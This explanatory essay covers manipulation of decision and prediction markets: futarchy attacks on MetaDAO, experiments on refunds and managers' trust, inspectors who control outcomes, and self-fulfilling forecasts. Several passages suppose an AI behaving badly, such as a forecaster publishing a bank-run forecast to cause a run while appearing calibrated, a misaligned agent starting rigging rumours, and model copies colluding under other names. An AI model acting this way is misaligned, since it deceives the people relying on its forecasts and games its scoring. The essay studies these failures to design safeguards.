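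Hiring the worse contractor 5% of the time lowers the line's average chance of opening on time by only half a point. The payments are a bigger problem. A market maker with b = 100 that starts at 50% can normally lose up to $69 on each contractor. With a multiplier of 20 it can lose $1,386, and if the ministry reduces the chance of a random choice to 1%, it can lose $6,931. The possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. Traders can lose more too. The manipulator's $28.8 stake could become a debt of $575, so the ministry would have to collect large deposits in advance. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) adapts the method to tradable contracts and suggests insurance to move the organiser's risk to a third party.

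The ministry must also be willing to hire the contractor that everyone expects to do worse, if the draw selects it. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager's promise to do this would not be credible. If traders expect the ministry to ignore such a draw, they can again lie about A without risking a loss.

Even a ministry that kept its word would get limited protection, because the repair assumes that traders have no outside interest in the decision. In the example, the lie raises B's chance of being hired from 5% to 95%. If B's contract is worth $1,000 to the agent, the agent gains $900 on average at an expected cost of $4.50. The repair only makes lying cost as much as it does in an ordinary market, which is little to a manipulator with a large contract at stake.

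Hudson avoids random choices by scoring each forecaster on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering the ministry towards a more predictable option makes everyone's forecasts more accurate, so it gives nobody an advantage. In a toy environment, training on this score also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned, and did so faster than taking away the incentive for it.

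This works only if the forecasters compete with each other. Their scores always add up to zero, so if they are all copies of one model and aim to maximize their combined score, they have no reason to be accurate. The main proof also assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and aims only for a high score.

### An experiment with two urns

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested whether people exploit refunds. In the experiment, 398 online workers traded, one at a time, on two urns of 100 balls each. Each urn held either 32 or 68 black balls, and the trader knew which. A computer whose goal was to draw a black ball then chose one urn to draw from and refunded all bets on the other. In half the rounds, the starting prices let a trader earn more by getting the worse urn chosen.

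In those rounds, the two prices together were about six points further from the truth when they influenced the choice than in markets without a decision. The effect on the choice itself was small:

| How the computer chose | Worse urn had the higher price | Computer chose the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| No choice; it drew from both | 17.4% | – |
| At random, ignoring prices | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| At random, favouring the higher price | 21.5% | 40.2% |
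| Always the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Teschner and colleagues conclude that randomness does more harm than manipulation, but their rule was a poor test of the repair. It was close to a coin flip and apparently did not scale up payments for unlikely choices. If it had followed the higher price 95% of the time, about 24% of choices would have been wrong instead of 40.2%.

In a second experiment, 186 workers traded in pairs, and the manipulation seemed to disappear. This makes sense because a second trader can undo the manipulator's push and leave the manipulator with losses. But the margin of error was about ten points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed another six-point effect.

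The traders also passed up a lot of money. When manipulation paid, it earned about five times as much as honest trading on average, and traders could see the expected payouts on their screens. The researchers admit that even they felt tempted to trade honestly in trial runs, because pushing a price towards the truth is a strong habit. An AI agent that calculates its best trade each time might not have that habit.

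### MetaDAO

A few organisations already use decision markets to govern themselves. Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government* describes MetaDAO, which launched in November 2023 and runs on the Solana blockchain. MetaDAO uses *futarchy*, Robin Hanson's proposal for government by decision market. Traders bet on what MetaDAO's token will be worth if a proposal passes and what it will be worth if the proposal fails. The proposal passes if the first price is sufficiently higher than the second.

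Neodyme's *Security Peer Review* explains how the refunds work. A trader who deposits $100 receives 100 "pass" dollars and 100 "fail" dollars, and can use each kind to buy tokens in the matching market. If the proposal passes, the pass holdings turn into real money and tokens and the fail holdings become void. If it fails, the reverse happens, and a trader who used only pass dollars gets the whole $100 back.

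At least one trader has openly tried to manipulate a decision market. In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, a founder recounts how Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 worth of tokens below the market price, then spent $250,000 trying to get the proposal through, much of it on tokens in the pass market. Other traders sold to him at prices they thought far too high, and the proposal failed. The attack was large for MetaDAO, whose markets each had a total volume of only $100,000 to $500,000 at the time.

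But Hawkins probably did not lose $250,000, because under the rules he should have recovered whatever he had put into the pass market once the proposal failed. The traders who stopped him earned nothing from those sales either. They had reason to sell because they would have made a large profit if the proposal had passed and lost nothing if it failed. The outcome depended on which side brought more money and tokens, so it is weak evidence that manipulation is expensive.

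The forum post *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* calculates when such an attack would be profitable. Suppose a consultant asks an organisation for $1 million for useless work. The organisation's token is worth 98 cents if the proposal passes and $1 if it fails, and the proposal passes only if the pass price is at least 2% higher than the fail price. The consultant must therefore keep the pass price at $1.02 by buying tokens, overpaying by 4 cents for each. If other traders sell 10 million tokens, the attack costs $400,000 and earns $1 million. It loses money only if they sell more than 25 million. If the proposal fails, the consultant loses little more than the cost of submitting it. A reply to the post argues that traders would be more willing to sell than this example suggests, because an organisation that approves one bad payment will probably approve others, which makes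 its token worth much less than 98 cents.

The post also describes an attack that works even when the prices are right. A company asks for a $500,000 grant in return for services worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its existing support if the proposal fails. The token is worth 99 cents if the organisation pays but, because of the threat, only 96.5 cents if it refuses, so the market approves the grant. Once the threat has been made, paying is the better option, but it rewards the threat. The post concludes that somebody has to screen proposals, and that whoever does can abuse that power.

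The stakes have grown since Hawkins's attempt. According to SolanaFloor, a MetaDAO decision market led to Ranger Finance's funds being returned to its token holders in 2026, after the company was accused of misstating its revenue. Ranger Finance had raised $8 million.

### When managers suspect manipulation

Most decision-makers would still make the final decision themselves, so a price affects them only as far as they trust it. In *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (2022), Choo, Kaplan and Zultan tested that trust in an experiment with 168 students. Each session had eight traders and four managers, and lasted 14 rounds.

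One of three states was true in each round. Half the traders learned that one of the false states was false, and the other half learned that the second was false, so together they could identify the true state. They traded one contract for each state. The managers saw every trade and then voted either for a policy that matched one of the states or for the status quo. The right policy earned each manager 400 points, a wrong one lost them 400, and the status quo earned them 100. A manager therefore needed to be more than 62.5% sure of a state to vote for its policy.

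In some rounds, two of the eight traders were manipulators, who earned 1,000 points if the managers adopted the policy for the state they knew to be false. In half the sessions, everyone learned at the start of each round whether there were manipulators. In the other half, the managers and the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators.

| Manipulators in the round? | Did the managers know? | True state had the highest price | Votes that followed the highest price | Managers adopted the right policy |
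|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| No | No | 95% | 76% | 76% |
| Yes | Yes | 75% | 59% | 59% |
| Yes | No | 68% | 58% | 43% |

The second row shows the effect of suspicion alone. The prices were as reliable as in the first row, but the managers followed them less often. Always voting for the highest-priced state would have earned 374 points a round, while the managers' actual votes were worth 237, so they gave up 37% of the available gain. Suspicion doesn't explain all of this, because managers who knew there were no manipulators still gave up 9%. With only seven sessions of each kind, the fall in right decisions from 93% to 76% is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

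When there were manipulators, the managers' votes were worth less than the 100 points they could have had by ignoring the market. Following the price would still have been better on average than the status quo, but managers voted against it in 30% of cases when they knew about the manipulators and 21% when they didn't. This was a mistake, because the manipulators mostly narrowed the gaps between prices and seldom gave the false state the highest price. When the highest price was at least four times the second highest, the state with the highest price was the true one in 25 of 28 rounds.

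The manipulators also benefited, earning an average of 605 points when everyone knew about them and 667 when the others were unsure. They would have earned 250 if they had done nothing and the managers had adopted the right policy.

A misaligned agent can therefore do harm just by being suspected. If it wants the ministry to keep its existing trains, it may only need to start a rumour that somebody is rigging the market, which costs nothing and requires no trades. Choo and colleagues suggest publishing traders' conflicts of interest and the past accuracy of similar markets. The ministry could also decide in advance how large a lead one option needs before it will act, which would make it harder to sway its decision with a rumour.

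### Traders who can change the outcome

So far the manipulator has changed what people believe about an event, but some participants can change the event itself. The traders Dai and colleagues studied apparently did this by buying Bitcoin just before a contract settled. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das analyse a market in which the traders also decide the result.

Their model has two such traders, who could be inspectors, each responsible for half of the rail line. Each inspector has examined one half. A contract pays $1 if both halves pass, 50 cents if one passes and nothing if neither does. The first inspector trades, the second may trade, and then both announce their decisions.

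If the second inspector is likely to trade, the two end up colluding without an agreement. Suppose the first inspector expects the other half to have problems. She pushes the price from 50 to 20 cents and fails her own half. The second can then push the price to zero and fail his half too, whatever he found. With b = 100, she earns $47 and he earns $22. She stops at 20 cents because at any lower price he would earn more by passing his half. The final price is exactly right, but the line stays closed even if both halves are sound.

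The price becomes informative if the second inspector is likely enough to stay out of the market and report honestly. With the logarithmic scoring rule, that probability has to be at least 80%, and in one of the paper's examples it has to be 96%. The ministry would do better to ban inspectors from trading. If AI systems carry out the inspections, it would also have to make sure copies of the same model don't trade under another name.

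### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecaster can also change an event just by publishing its forecast. Scoring rules don't account for this. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy, in a 1956 paper on scoring rules, explicitly assumed that the forecaster could not influence the event.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect one. If the AI publishes a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

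p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both accurate, because publishing either one makes it the true chance of a run, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. A forecast of 60% would also prove accurate, but its expected score is worse, at 0.24. An AI whose goal is for the bank to fail can therefore publish 90% without hurting its score. Its record will look perfectly calibrated, because about 90% of the banks that it gives this forecast will have a run.

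An AI that cares only about its score would go further and announce that a run is certain. That raises the chance to 94.6% and gives the AI an expected Brier score of 0.054. Its best reassuring forecast, 3% when the real chance is 8%, has an expected score of about 0.078. The scoring rule therefore rewards the AI for causing a run, although nobody gave it that goal.

The ministry could face a similar problem. Suppose that ordering trains would put pressure on the contractor and raise the line's chance of opening on time from 20% to 50%. The ministry orders the trains if the forecast is 50% but not if it is 20%, so either forecast would prove accurate. The 20% forecast has the better expected Brier score, 0.16 instead of 0.25, so paying for accuracy favours the forecast that makes a delay more likely.

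Better scoring rules can reduce the exaggeration. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, a suitable rule can make the highest-scoring report as close to accurate as desired if the forecast's influence is limited. No rule can do this for questions with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs simple rules that remove the incentive to manipulate in a model with audits. But a forecaster that wants a run for its own reasons can still forecast 90% instead of 10% if either forecast would be accurate.

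Markets also tend towards accurate forecasts, but they may make this problem worse. Suppose depositors respond to a market price as they did to the newspaper, and the price is 10%. With b = 100, a manipulator can push it to 61% for about $84. The chance of a run is then slightly above the price, so honest traders buy until the price reaches 90%. They add to the distortion instead of reversing it, and the manipulator profits because the shares bought for $84 are now worth about $238.

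One option is to ask for forecasts that depend on the response, such as the chance of a run if the central bank guarantees deposits and the chance if it does not. Publishing both forecasts has less influence of its own, because they already account for what the central bank does. But the central bank will take only one action, so nobody can score the forecast for the other, and a forecaster can again lie about it without penalty.
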